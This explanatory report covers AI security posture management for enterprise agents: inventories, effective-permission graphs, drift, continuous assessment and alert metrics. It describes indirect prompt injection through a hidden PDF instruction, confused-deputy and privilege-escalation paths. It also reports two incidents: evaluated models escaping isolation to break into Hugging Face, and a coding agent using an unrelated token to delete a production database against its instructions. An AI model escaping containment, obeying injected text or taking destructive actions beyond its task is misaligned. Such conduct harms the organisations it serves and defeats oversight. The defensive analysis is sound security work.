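# AI Security Posture Management: Detecting Behavioural Drift and Unsanctioned Agents in Enterprises

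## What AI agents are and what security posture management does

AI security posture management (AI-SPM) is the ongoing discovery and assessment of an organisation's AI systems. It covers their configuration, permissions and, in broader definitions, behaviour. Cloud-security vendors introduced the term when these systems were mostly models and the data that feeds them. The term now also covers AI agents, which are programs that read company data and act on company systems, often without a person approving each step.

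### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, but cannot open a mailbox or change a record on its own. An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and tools carry them out. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) break this into three conditions that an investigator can check: the program connects to a model, over the internet or on the same machine; it runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions; and it has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command shell, a browser or the file system. Commercial coding assistants and home-made scripts of a few dozen lines both qualify, but chatbots that only answer questions do not.

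A hypothetical agent in a company's accounts department reads supplier invoices from a shared mailbox, queries the ledger, drafts payment records and can export files. When an invoice arrives, the program running the agent sends the model text containing its standing instructions, a description of each tool and the message itself. The model might output a request to look up purchase order 4471 in the ledger. The program runs the query, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, whose next output may be a request to draft a payment. The loop ends when the model's output contains no further request.

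The model never touches the ledger. The surrounding program does, under whatever account it holds, so access controls have to apply to the program.

Many agents also have memory. Within a run, this is the growing block of text. Between runs, the program may store notes, for instance that a certain supplier always leaves out order numbers, and add them to the model's input next time.

Each agent also acts under an identity. Patel (2026), in *AI Agent Posture Management*, lists service accounts (accounts that belong to software rather than a person), API keys and OAuth applications as typical forms, and argues that identity reviews often miss them because agents do not log in as people do. Other agents use an employee's account. According to DoControl's *What Is AI SPM?* (2026), audit logs then record the agent's actions as the employee's. DoControl, which sells data-protection software, says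 non-human identities account for roughly 70% of all activity in Microsoft's environments and close to 40% in Google Workspace. It does not explain how it counted, and the term "non-human identities" also covers much software that is not an agent.

### How agents connect to company systems

An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. If the ledger has an MCP server, any agent that supports the protocol can list the server's tools and call them. Some of these servers run on the employee's own computer, where the agent's software starts them as subprocesses with the permissions of the employee's user account. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, in which tools that change the state of the world, rather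 than only look things up, rose from 27% to 65% of usage.

An OAuth grant is a recorded consent that lets one application act on a user's or organisation's account in another. For example, when an employee clicks "Allow" to connect an application to their email, the mail provider records the application and the kinds of access it was given. The provider then issues the application a token, which it sends with its requests in place of a password. Access can continue until the grant expires or somebody revokes it, though the employee may have forgotten about it by then. DoControl describes employees who connect free email summarisers and meeting-note tools to Gmail, Google Drive and Slack in this way without the security team's knowledge.

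The invoice agent has access to the mailbox through an OAuth grant and queries the ledger through an MCP server. Reading the record of only one of these connections would not show the agent's effective permissions, meaning everything it can do in practice, including through inherited, delegated and combined access.

### Why unchanged code can behave differently

Most security checks assume that the same program with the same settings does the same thing. This holds well for ordinary software, but Fiddler AI's *AI Security Posture Management in the Age of Agents* argues that it fails for agents. A container (a packaged program) runs the same code each time it starts, whereas an agent selects its tools as it runs, and its output varies between runs. Fiddler AI sells monitoring software and so has an interest in making this argument, but the mechanism is easy to see in the invoice agent.

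Suppose nobody edits the agent between Monday and Tuesday. On Tuesday a supplier's PDF invoice arrives with an instruction to export the supplier list, hidden in white text on a white background. The code handles this PDF as it handled Monday's, but the model receives its instructions and the invoice as one stream of text and may follow the hidden instruction. Checkmarx, another security vendor, says traditional applications usually keep user input separate from system instructions, whereas retrieved documents and tool outputs can also influence the behaviour of an application built on a language model. Microsoft (2026) calls this attack indirect prompt injection and considers it particularly dangerous for agents that modify databases, trigger workflows or read sensitive data. A hijacked agent is one that an attacker has redirected in this way.

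Attackers are only one cause of changes in an agent's behaviour. A note saved in the agent's memory can affect later runs. The operator of an MCP server can rewrite a tool's description, which the model reads as part of its input. Someone can edit the agent's standing instructions, which may be stored in a settings page rather than in the code. Canale and Soulis point out that in most agents, changing one environment variable, a setting outside the program, is enough to send requests along a different route, possibly to a different model. Many model services also choose each next word partly at random, so two runs on identical input can produce different results.

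Behavioural drift is a lasting change in how an agent acts on comparable tasks, so variation from run to run does not by itself count as drift.

### From cloud posture to AI posture

The term "posture" predates AI security posture management. *Security Posture*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as "the security status of an enterprise's networks, information, and systems", based on the people, equipment and policies available for defence and on the capacity to react as the situation changes. Posture is therefore a condition, like a door left unlocked, while detection means noticing an event, like a burglar coming in.

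Cloud security posture management (CSPM) applies posture management to rented computing and storage. The software reads the settings of a company's cloud accounts, compares them with a set of rules and lists the violations. A typical finding is a storage bucket that anyone on the internet can open. Data security posture management (DSPM) looks for sensitive data and for the people and programs that can access it. In the same bucket, it might find files derived from customers' health records. Fiddler AI uses nearly the same example to explain that AI-SPM also shows which agent reads the bucket and what the agent does with the contents.

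The analyst firm KuppingerCole sees the succession of names as labels for one capability aimed at different targets. In its view, all these products connect to an environment, assess its state against policy and list what is wrong. That seems right about the method, but KuppingerCole grants that the targets differ in their architecture, risks, owners and remedies, and these differences affect what a tool can find.

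Some AI-SPM findings are familiar from ordinary cloud security. Microsoft's *AI security posture management* includes checks for whether an AI service has a private network endpoint and whether it authenticates callers by identity. Other findings apply only to agents. For example, Microsoft describes how an attacker could go through an internet-facing interface to reach an agent connected to sensitive data. Its software also examines combinations of tools and flags agents that have both high autonomy and high exposure to indirect prompt injection, and it recommends adding human approval for those agents. Microsoft treats "coordinator" agents separately because an attacker who compromises one gains influence over all the agents it directs.

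A posture management tool would report a finding of this kind for the invoice agent before anything had gone wrong, because the agent combines two traits that are unremarkable on their own. It reads a mailbox that outsiders can send mail to, and it can export files.

### Competing definitions of AI-SPM

Berthoty (2025), in *AI Security Market Report*, credits the term "AI security posture management" (AI-SPM) to cloud-security vendors such as Wiz and says it first meant discovering which models a company used and where they ran. The security foundation OWASP covered the category in an October 2024 white paper. Torkura (2024), in *Emerging GenAI Security Solutions*, a slide summary of that paper, calls AI-SPM "a new industry term promoted by vendors & analysts".

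Published definitions share the same core elements. Tenable's *AI security posture management (AI-SPM)*, updated in September 2026, covers the discovery of models, services, pipelines and training data, the identities that can reach them, and the misconfigurations and excess permissions that put them at risk. Tenable stresses that the work is continuous, but this means continuously assessing configuration and access. Its definition does not cover what an AI system does once it is running.

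Rapid7's *What Is AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)?* has the same core and lists runtime behaviour among the things to assess. But when Rapid7 describes monitoring in detail, it writes only that this "may include" analysis of runtime behaviour.

Fiddler AI has the most demanding definition of AI-SPM. It counts behavioural baselines and drift detection among six core capabilities, adds the blocking of unsafe inputs and outputs, and treats a product that only scans configurations as a failed form of AI-SPM. It argues that a tool that audits permissions once a day cannot detect an agent that starts to act unsafely between scans.

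Other sellers scatter across the same range:

- Microsoft, in its Defender documentation, puts misconfigurations, risky settings and excessive permissions under posture management, and lists the inspection and blocking of live tool calls as a separate capability. It sells both.
- Palo Alto Networks' *AI Security Posture Management* combines an inventory and a review of agents' access with the blocking of data theft in progress.
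- SecurityWeek carried a definition that extends to the inspection and control of live traffic. Its author, Maor, works for Cato Networks, a network-security company.
- OX Security keeps the term narrow, as inventory and the flagging of exposures, while promoting a category of its own as the successor.

Vendors tend to define AI security posture management by what their own products cover. DoControl makes this complaint about its competitors, then proposes a definition centred on data in workplace applications, which is what DoControl protects. Analysts, who have less at stake, have not settled the definition either. Berthoty puts posture management and the runtime protection of applications in separate categories. KuppingerCole finds the label on at least four different architectures, including cloud scanners that now inventory AI services and runtime-protection products "with a posture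 dashboard bolted on". It advises buyers to decide what scope they need before looking for products with the label.

The disagreement matters in practice. A product that fully meets Tenable's definition of AI-SPM could detect nothing new when the invoice agent exports the supplier list to a stranger, because the agent's settings and permissions would not have changed.

### Three questions

Because the label is so unreliable, it is easier to organise the subject by what a security team needs to know: which agents exist, what they can do, and what they are doing.

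An inventory records which agents an organisation has, along with their owners, purposes and approvals. The invoice agent's entry would list an owner in accounts and give its purpose as preparing supplier payments. Agents missing from the inventory may be part of shadow AI, the use of AI outside approved systems and processes. The organisation has to find these agents before it can review their permissions. Canale and Soulis observe that researchers studying attacks on agents mostly assume the organisation already knows which agents it has.

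An agent's permissions and connections determine what it can do. A reviewer can check much of this while the agent is idle, such as whether its mailbox grant covers every folder or whether its export tool can write outside the company. Finding out what the agent is actually doing requires records of it at work. An agent with permission to export files may do so every Friday for the auditors, or it may have done so only once, last night, and nobody in accounts can explain why.

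Tenable offers four guiding questions about where AI resources are, who can access them, whether that access is necessary, and whether weaknesses form an attack path. All four concern what exists and what can be reached. Patel also asks whether an agent's behaviour still matches policy and intent, and whether someone can explain or stop its actions when things go wrong. The dispute over definitions is therefore almost entirely about whether posture management should cover what agents do.

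### Measuring behaviour and alerts

A trace is the ordered record of an agent's tool calls, their arguments and their results. In one trace, the invoice agent opened message 812, queried order 4471, received a match and drafted a payment of €4,180. A baseline is the reference record against which later behaviour is compared. For the invoice agent, it might be two months of traces in which, on a typical run, the agent reads one message, queries the ledger two or three times, drafts one payment and exports nothing.

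Suppose software compares every run with the baseline and raises an alert when a run differs too much from it. In one hypothetical month, the agent completes 1,000 runs, and attackers hijack 10 of them. The software raises alerts on 8 of the hijacked runs and on 20 harmless ones.

- The base rate is the share of all examined cases that are real cases, here 10 runs in 1,000, or 1%.
- Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of real cases that raise an alert, here 8 in 10, or 80%.
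- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alert, here 20 in 990, or about 2%.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 8 in 28, or about 29%, so an analyst who opens an alert will usually find an ordinary invoice.

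## How continuous assessment differs from a one-time check

One way to check an agent is to compare every run with a baseline, as in the example above. A more traditional way is a static check, which assesses the agent's configuration or permissions at one moment, before it goes live and again every few months.

### What a static check proves

Suppose a reviewer examines the invoice agent on 1 March. The agent passes because company policy allows all of its permissions, including exporting files for outside auditors.

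The pass proves that the settings the reviewer read complied with the company's written rules on 1 March. It does not cover settings the reviewer never opened, such as group memberships in a separate identity system, or show what the agent does with its permissions.

A static check is worth doing because it can expose an overly broad mailbox grant before anyone abuses it, but relying on an old result is risky. In US federal agencies, an official has to authorise a system before it goes into operation. *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues, 2011), NIST's guidance for those agencies, points out that this first authorisation rests on evidence from one point in time, while systems and their surroundings keep changing.

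An agent can go beyond its task even when the enterprise knows about it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models the company was evaluating in July 2026 got around their isolation from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### What makes the result stale

At least six kinds of change can invalidate the March result. Only some of them leave a record in the agent's configuration that a later scan can find.

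| Change | Example for the invoice agent | Configuration record? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New tool | An employee connects a tool that edits supplier records | Yes, unless the operator of an existing MCP server adds the tool at its end |
| Edited instructions | Someone adds a line telling the agent to treat urgent invoices as approved | Yes, if the file or settings page keeps a history of edits |
| Changed model version | The provider puts a newer model behind the name that the agent requests | Only if the settings name a fixed version |
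| Accumulated memory | The agent has saved a note that one supplier never needs an order number | No, the note is stored data |
| New delegation | An administrator adds the agent's account to a group, or another agent starts passing it tasks | Usually, but often in a different system |
| Changed data behind an old permission | Someone moves payroll files into a folder that the agent could always read | No, the permission is the same as before |

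Memory and changed data are the hardest cases for a configuration scan. A separate search of the folder could find the payroll files, and a patient reviewer could read the agent's notes. But only the agent's behaviour shows whether either one matters, when it stops looking up order numbers or opens a payroll file. Behaviour is also the only sign that the provider has swapped the model without notice.

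Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, give a similar list for software built on language models. Their "model drift" category includes feedback loops, refreshed search indexes, configuration drift and gradual shifts in the inputs. The label is a little misleading, since in most of these cases the model stays the same and its surroundings change.

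A result can also become outdated even if nothing about the agent or its environment changes. If the company wrote its rules before its security team had heard of indirect prompt injection, they would not have required the reviewer to ask who can send mail to the mailbox. Dempsey and colleagues therefore want organisations to re-examine their safeguards when they get new information about threats, as well as when systems change.

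### Three things called "continuous"

ISACA's *Information Security Continuous Monitoring* observes that continuous monitoring means different things to different professions. In products for AI agents, it can mean frequent scanning, event-triggered re-evaluation or runtime monitoring of actions, so the term alone does not specify how often checks happen or what they cover.

Frequent scanning repeats a static check on a schedule. Each scan is more recent than the March review but has the same limits. This sense of "continuous" is closest to the official American usage. Dempsey and colleagues define the term as assessment "at a frequency sufficient to support risk-based security decisions", and add that data collection happens at discrete intervals, however frequent. By that definition, an annual check of something that rarely changes can count as continuous.

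Event-triggered re-evaluation starts in response to, for example, a new OAuth grant, an edit to the agent's instructions or a security incident elsewhere in the company. It can begin within seconds, but only if the change produces an event and the event reaches the assessment software. Some changes, such as the agent saving a note to memory, may not produce an event.

Runtime monitoring tracks the agent's actions as it works. It is the only one of the three techniques that would detect the invoice agent using a permission it already had to export the supplier list to a stranger. Some monitors record the tool call and raise an alert only after the file has been sent. Others intercept the call and hold it until it passes a check. Neither kind will reveal a dangerous permission that the agent has never used, but a configuration scan can easily find one.

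Continuous assessment re-evaluates both an agent's permissions and its behaviour while the agent runs, so in practice it needs techniques for checking each. Buyers of a product described as continuous should ask what data it reads and what triggers a reassessment.

### Where the idea comes from

Continuous assessment of security controls predates its use for AI. In 1997 the White House budget office required federal agencies to review their security controls and make sure the controls kept working. A 2002 law, the Federal Information Security Management Act, set a minimum of one assessment a year. Dempsey and colleagues later described an ongoing programme in which an organisation decides what to measure and how often, collects and analyses the data, responds, and revises the programme.

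Their example is an inventory of the devices on a network. When the inventory is wrong, staff look for the cause, which might be an ignored procedure, a faulty tool or an attack. They then correct both the inventory and the cause. An inventory of agents needs the same treatment, since an unexplained entry may be a clerical error or the first sign of an intruder.

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) applies re-evaluation to individual access requests. It compares older networks to an airport where passengers go through one checkpoint and everyone past it is trusted. Zero trust puts the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource. The organisation grants access for one session at a time, with only the privileges the task requires. It can require new authorisation after a set period, when the requester asks for something new or when the requester's activity looks unusual. The guidance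 covers software as well as people, so it fits agents even though it predates them.

NIST also distinguishes between two ways of judging a request. A "singular" check looks at each request in isolation, which is quick but can miss an attacker who stays within the account's role. A "contextual" check also considers recent history. In NIST's example, a human resources employee normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day, and a contextual check may raise an alert when the number suddenly passes 100, even though the employee has permission to open each record. Likewise, the invoice agent is allowed to look up any supplier in the ledger, but looking up all of them in one night would be odd.

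NIST has worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 zero-trust systems from commercially available technology, but this does not show how well such systems contain agents. An access check can confirm that an invoice agent is allowed to read the ledger at that moment, but it cannot directly determine whether reading the ledger is related to the invoice the agent is processing.

### One assessment cycle

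An employee in accounts connects the invoice agent to a new tool that can edit supplier records in the ledger, so that the agent can keep suppliers' addresses up to date. The platform that runs the agent logs the change, and the log entry triggers an assessment.

The assessment software matches the event to the agent's inventory entry, which lists the tools the reviewer approved in March. The new tool is not on the list. The software then works out what the agent can do with the tool combined with its existing access (see the next section). It finds that text from outside the company can now influence a program that edits suppliers' bank details.

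An analyst opens the case at 10:45. By then the agent has completed three more runs, and in one of them it changed a supplier's account number because an invoice said the old account had closed. The company recorded the baseline before the tool for editing supplier records existed, so any use of the tool would look abnormal, and the baseline can't help the analyst judge this change. The analyst asks the accounts department to phone the supplier on a number from an old contract, and the supplier confirms the change.

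The finding is still valid even though the agent has done nothing wrong, because anyone who can send a convincing invoice could redirect a payment.

Dempsey and colleagues give an organisation four basic responses to a risk, all of which are open to the company here:

- accept it, and write down why;
- avoid it, by disconnecting the tool;
- transfer it, for instance to an insurer;
- mitigate it, by changing what the tool can do.

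The company chooses mitigation. The agent can still edit addresses and phone numbers, but a person must approve any change to a bank account. Someone tries a bank-account edit to check that the tool holds it for approval. The analyst records the decision, adds the tool to the inventory and marks the baseline as out of date. The agent keeps its authorisation on new terms, in line with NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, which lists ongoing authorisation among the intended outcomes of monitoring.

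Everything up to 10:45 would have been wasted if nobody had opened the case. Dempsey and colleagues consider an organisation's plan for acting on its data at least as important as collecting the data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported such a failure at OpenAI, which missed several warning signs before the intrusion and did not act on them.

### How long a harmful change goes unnoticed

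The cycle above took less than an hour because connecting the tool produced an event. With only scheduled checks, spaced *T* apart, a change made at time *u* after one check goes undetected for *T* − *u*, until the next check. If harmful changes are spread evenly across the interval, the average delay is *T*/2.

A permission that someone grants and withdraws between checks may go undetected. If it lasts *L*, shorter than *T*, the chance that a check occurs while it is active is *L*/*T*. The table applies both formulas and assumes that the invoice agent's 1,000 monthly runs are spread evenly around the clock.

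| Time between checks | Mean time undetected | Longest time undetected | Agent runs in the mean time | Chance of catching a ten-minute permission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | about 1,500 | 1 in 12,960 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 24 hours | about 17 | 1 in 144 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | fewer than 1 | 1 in 6 |

An hourly scan catches lasting changes much sooner than a quarterly review, but it is likely to miss a change that lasts only ten minutes, which is long enough for an agent to export a supplier list. For the same reason, scans used to discover agents also tend to miss those that run only occasionally.

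These figures are best cases, since they assume that the check recognises the change as harmful and that somebody reads the result immediately. If analysts read findings once each morning, a finding waits about 12 hours on average, so the total delay with hourly scans is roughly 12.5 hours. Scanning every minute would save less than half an hour, so the company would gain more by having someone read findings in the afternoon too.

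A team that holds its changes until just after a quarterly review gets nearly 90 days of exposure, double the average for changes spread evenly over the quarter. Scans at fixed times can also miss short-lived changes. If a scheduled job opens a permission at five past every hour and closes it at a quarter past, a scan on the hour will never catch it, but scans at random times can. If the permission opens for ten minutes once a day, one randomly timed scan in each hour has about a 60% chance of catching it at least once in five days.

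Event-triggered re-evaluation does not depend on the interval between checks, so it can catch every permission that lasts only ten minutes, if the system granting the permission reports it.

### Are limits set in advance better than monitoring?

In every row of the table, the agent has some time to do harm before anyone notices, and monitoring that reports an export afterwards cannot undo it. A limit that the company sets in advance applies from the first attempt. If the export tool can send files only to the auditors' address, a hidden instruction to send the supplier list elsewhere fails, whatever the model outputs and even if nobody notices the attack.

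This is a strong objection to relying on monitoring, and sellers of security software concede much of it. *What CISOs need to know about AI agent runtime security*, from the identity-software company Okta, advises companies to start with fixed rules, applied in layers. The first layer limits an agent to the access held by the person it works for, the second sets a general scope, and the third controls individual resources. Okta adds that an agent can still do significant damage while staying entirely within its permitted scope, for instance by combining permitted actions in unauthorised ways. A post from RSA Conference, a security-industry event, likewise says the biggest problems come from well-meant actions that are within approved permissions but wrong for the situation.

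Neither source is neutral, but the invoice agent example supports what they say. The agent has to be able to draft payments. A company could cap the amount and restrict the payee to known suppliers, and should do both. Within those limits, the agent could still draft a second payment for an invoice the company settled last week. A rule against duplicate invoice numbers would stop the simplest version of this mistake, but there would still be others that nobody had written a rule for.

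Zhang and colleagues make a broader case for monitoring. They argue that because language models are non-deterministic, formal methods cannot provide the same guarantees for them as for ordinary software components, and that organisations should expect security failures as a normal condition of operation. Their position paper does not measure how well monitoring works. The argument is also weaker against hard limits, because it only rules out guarantees about what the model will output. The limit on the export tool is a few lines of conventional code in the program around the model, and that code can block an address every time.

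Limits on an agent also go stale, because a limit is a piece of configuration and everything that makes a check stale applies to it. Somebody widens the export rule for the year-end audit and forgets to narrow it again. The company changes auditors, but the old firm's address stays on the list of permitted recipients. A rule confines the agent to one folder, and then payroll files are moved into that folder, where the agent can reach them. Dempsey and colleagues ask whether each safeguard is in place as planned and whether the plan is still adequate. They also warn that security metrics from unassessed controls are like readings from a broken scale.

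Enterprises should first set limits that block any action an agent never needs. They should then use monitoring to watch the actions that must stay possible and to confirm that the limits still hold. Tight limits make both tasks easier because an agent with fewer possible actions produces fewer events to judge.

### What continuous assessment costs

Dempsey and colleagues warn that ongoing assessment can take a lot of time and money, and that it is impractical to assess every aspect of every control at all times. With agents, much of the expense comes from logs. Zhang and colleagues recommend that an organisation record raw prompts, retrieved documents, their origin, and the output of each tool.

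A log that stores every model input in full grows faster than the number of calls, because each call includes all the earlier text. If every call adds one unit of text, *n* calls produce *n*(*n* + 1)/2 units of log, so a run with 4 calls produces 10 units and a run with 40 calls produces 820. Storing only what each call adds avoids the repetition, but investigators then have to reassemble the text to learn what the model received.

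Such logs are also sensitive. The invoice agent's would contain suppliers' bank details and whatever else people put in emails to the accounts department. If an agent works under an employee's account, its log is also a record of that employee's work. Zhang and colleagues propose storing hashes of retrieved passages, short fingerprints that reveal when a passage has changed. Hashes take little space and disclose little, but they would not show an investigator the white text hidden in a PDF. One compromise is to keep the full text for a few weeks and the hashes for much longer. The log store also needs protection from tampering, which Zhang and colleagues list among the attacks to expect.

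Continuous assessment also burdens the people who read the alerts. If the company has accepted a risk and the software does not suppress it, an hourly scan reports it 2,160 times in 90 days, while a quarterly review reports it once. Analysts who see the same harmless entry every hour learn to skip it, and may skip the new one beside it. Checks that interrupt work also burden everyone else. NIST cautions that repeatedly asking people to prove their identity for routine behaviour causes usability problems, and that a new zero-trust system will refuse some legitimate requests until administrators have tuned it. A later section covers how many alerts about agents are false.

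In their 2011 guidance, Dempsey and colleagues sensibly recommend checking a control more often if it changes often, protects an important system or has a known weakness, and less often if it is stable. The frequency can vary even within a single control. They would review the types of account on a system infrequently, but check often that departed employees' accounts have been removed. For the invoice agent, the company might re-evaluate the tool list and instructions whenever they change, scan the folder's contents daily and confirm the agent's owner once a year. It could reserve live monitoring for payments, exports and changes to bank details, where a delay of even half an hour could cost money.

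## What an agent is permitted to do and what it can actually reach

When the invoice agent gained a tool for editing supplier records, the assessment software had to determine what the agent could do by combining that tool with the access it already had. No single list shows this, because companies grant access in several ways and record it in several places.

### Kinds of permission

Microsoft Entra Agent ID gives AI agents their own accounts in a company's directory, the system that stores its users, groups and applications. Each account comes from a template called a blueprint, which many agents can share. Microsoft distinguishes the access a developer declares, the access an administrator grants and the access the agent ends up with. The declaration lists for the administrator what the developer thinks the agent needs, but does not itself grant any access.

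| Permission | Meaning | Example for the invoice agent | Where a reviewer finds it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declared | Access the developer asks for | Reading mail | The approval request |
| Granted | Access someone has given the agent directly | Reading the shared mailbox | The agent's own record |
| Inherited | Access that comes with a group, role or template | Reading the finance folder through a group | The group, role or template |
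| Delegated | Access the agent uses on a person's behalf | Searching a clerk's own mail when the clerk asks | The consent record and the clerk's permissions |
| Effective | Everything the agent can do in practice | All of its working access, plus whatever its tools can reach | Nowhere; someone has to compute it |
| Used | Access the agent exercised in a given period | Six permissions in 90 days | The logs |

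Inherited permissions are easy to miss. In Entra, an administrator can approve a permission once on a template, and every present and future agent made from that template inherits it. Microsoft warns in its documentation that these permissions do not appear on the agent's record in the administration website. They appear only in the token the agent receives when it runs. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), an independent test of the product, confirms that the agent's own record does not list them. A reviewer could see no permissions on that record and approve an agent that can read every employee's profile.

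Microsoft uses "effective permissions" to mean the merged contents of the token. A security team needs more than that, because a token covers only one service and doesn't show that somebody has moved payroll files into a folder the agent can open.

### Effective permissions as a graph

A better way to compute effective permissions is to treat them as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. The points are identities, groups, tokens, tools and data. An arrow from one point to another means that whoever controls the first can use, read or change the second. For the invoice agent, a small version has these paths:

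- agent → shared mailbox
- agent → service account → finance group → finance folder → payroll files
- agent → ledger server → the server's database account → supplier records and customer accounts
- agent → export tool → any outside address

The agent's effective permissions are everything it can reach by following arrows. To find them, software starts with the set *R*₀, which contains only the agent. At each step it forms *R*ₖ₊₁ by adding to *R*ₖ every point that an arrow from a point in *R*ₖ leads to, and it stops when a step adds nothing new.

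The first step finds the mailbox, the service account, the ledger server and the export tool. All four would look sensible to a reviewer who stopped there. The second step adds the finance group, the database account and outside addresses. The third adds the folder, supplier records and customer accounts, and the fourth adds payroll files. Nobody decided to give the agent payroll data or customer accounts. It reaches the customer accounts because the ledger server uses its own database account, which an engineer set up years ago for a wider purpose.

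Some access requires several conditions at once, which complicates the search for what an agent can reach. An Entra agent, for example, inherits a permission only if its template allows inheritance and an administrator has approved it. Software that checks only one of these conditions will overstate the agent's reach.

Other permissions let an agent add arrows to the graph. An agent that can assign roles can give itself or someone else access that was not there when the search began. Microsoft blocks some of these permissions for agents, but Compass Security successfully assigned 944 of the 1,041 permissions it tried. It classed six of those as dangerous, and some had much the same power as blocked permissions. In one demonstration, a tester who controlled a template owner's account signed in as an agent made from that template and used the agent's permissions to become a full administrator.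 The system allowed every step. The search therefore has to add the arrows an agent could create for itself and continue along them.

### The PocketOS deletion

A graph can also lack an arrow because nobody knew the agent could find a credential. According to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental businesses, on 24 April 2026. The two fullest accounts come from the parties to the dispute. Crane, PocketOS's founder, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* while much of his data was still missing. Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* for Railway, the company that hosted the database.

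By Crane's account, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the separate environment where developers test changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a Railway token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for any operation on the account. The agent deleted the production volume with one request, which Crane says took nine seconds.

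The accounts conflict over whether PocketOS could have used a weaker token. Crane writes that customers cannot limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says tokens can be limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available. He admits that Railway's token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion. But the narrower tokens restrict where a customer can use them, and Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for outside applications that connect through OAuth, so a token for production domains might still have been able to delete production data.

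As a graph, the incident is a path from the agent to the developer's files, the token, the whole Railway account and the production database. No attack was needed, and a review of the access PocketOS had deliberately given the agent would probably have missed this path. A review has to cover every credential in the places an agent can read, including old ones on a developer's laptop.

Crane also quotes a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. This is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because a model's explanation of its earlier output is just more generated text. But if Crane describes the setup accurately, the agent had been instructed not to run destructive commands unless the user requested them, and it ran one anyway.

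Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its programming interface deleted volumes immediately. Railway knew about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a deletion on 13 April, an employee told another customer that deletions through the interface were permanent and documented as such. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to the interface, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026). PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and Abdelwahab says Railway later recovered all the data.

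An undo window usefully complements permissions by limiting the damage when they are too broad. It does not help with data that has already left the company.

### Combinations that pass review one at a time

PocketOS had one token with far too much power. The invoice agent is risky because it can both read mail from strangers and export files, and its access to the ledger adds private data worth stealing. Accounts clerks do all of this every day, so a reviewer who looks at each permission separately has good reason to approve it.

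The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a similar agent. Six agencies from Australia, the UK, the United States, Canada and New Zealand wrote the guidance, and one of them, CISA (2026), announced it on 1 May. In a hypothetical scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The agencies call the agent a "confused deputy", meaning a trusted program that misuses its authority for someone who lacks it.

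Reviewing combinations of permissions by hand soon becomes impractical, because an agent with 40 permissions has 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible groups of three. Software can instead label each permission by whether it brings in untrusted text, opens private data or sends information out. A group of three is dangerous if it includes one permission of each kind. If 3 permissions bring in untrusted text, 12 different permissions open private data and 2 others send information out, there are 3 × 12 × 2 = 72 dangerous groups. Removing both permissions that send information out eliminates all 72, while removing one that opens private data eliminates only 6.

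The labels need to be applied carefully. A mailbox contains both private letters and text from strangers, so an agent that can only read and send mail already has the whole combination. Ways to send data out can also be hard to recognise. An agent that fetches web pages can put a bank account number into the address it requests, and whoever runs the site can then read the number.

For the invoice agent, a company can break the combination at any of three points:

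| Change | What it prevents | What the company loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept invoices only through a form with fixed fields | Most hidden instructions from outsiders | Suppliers who send ordinary PDFs |
| Let the agent look up only the order named on the invoice | Theft of the whole supplier list | Searches when the order number is missing |
| Send exports only to the auditors' address | Exports to strangers | Very little |

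The last change is the obvious one to make first, but a misleading invoice could still cause the agent to draft a false payment, since that attack needs no export. The agencies recommend human approval for actions where a mistake would be serious, such as sending data out over the network or deleting critical records. The designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval.

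They also recommend using separate agents for separate functions and controlling what passes between them. One agent could read invoices and pass on only a supplier number, an order number and an amount, while another queries the ledger. This works as long as the fields are narrow and software checks them. If the first agent can add a free-text comment, the comment can carry a hidden instruction to the second, so the path through the graph remains open.

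The guidance rests on the agencies' judgement and includes no measurements of how well these controls work. It also says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is stricter than many companies will like. An agent that drafts payments based on emails from strangers would be hard to justify under that rule.

### How much access goes unused

Companies could reduce the number of risky combinations by removing unused access. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) suggests they have a lot of it. Cyera sells data-security software and did the research with Oso, which sells software for restricting agents' permissions, so both stand to gain if the figure alarms readers.

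Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion application permissions over 90 days. It counts a permission as used if the worker exercises it at all, so opening one document counts as full use of the permission to read documents. The sample consists of companies that already buy tools for managing access and data risk. Oso acknowledges that these companies are only a slice of the market, and does not say how many are in the sample.

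The headline figure combines unused accounts with active accounts that have too many permissions, and the two problems need different remedies. In most applications, only 4 in 100 workers did anything during the 90 days, and workers who were active left 83% of their permissions unused.

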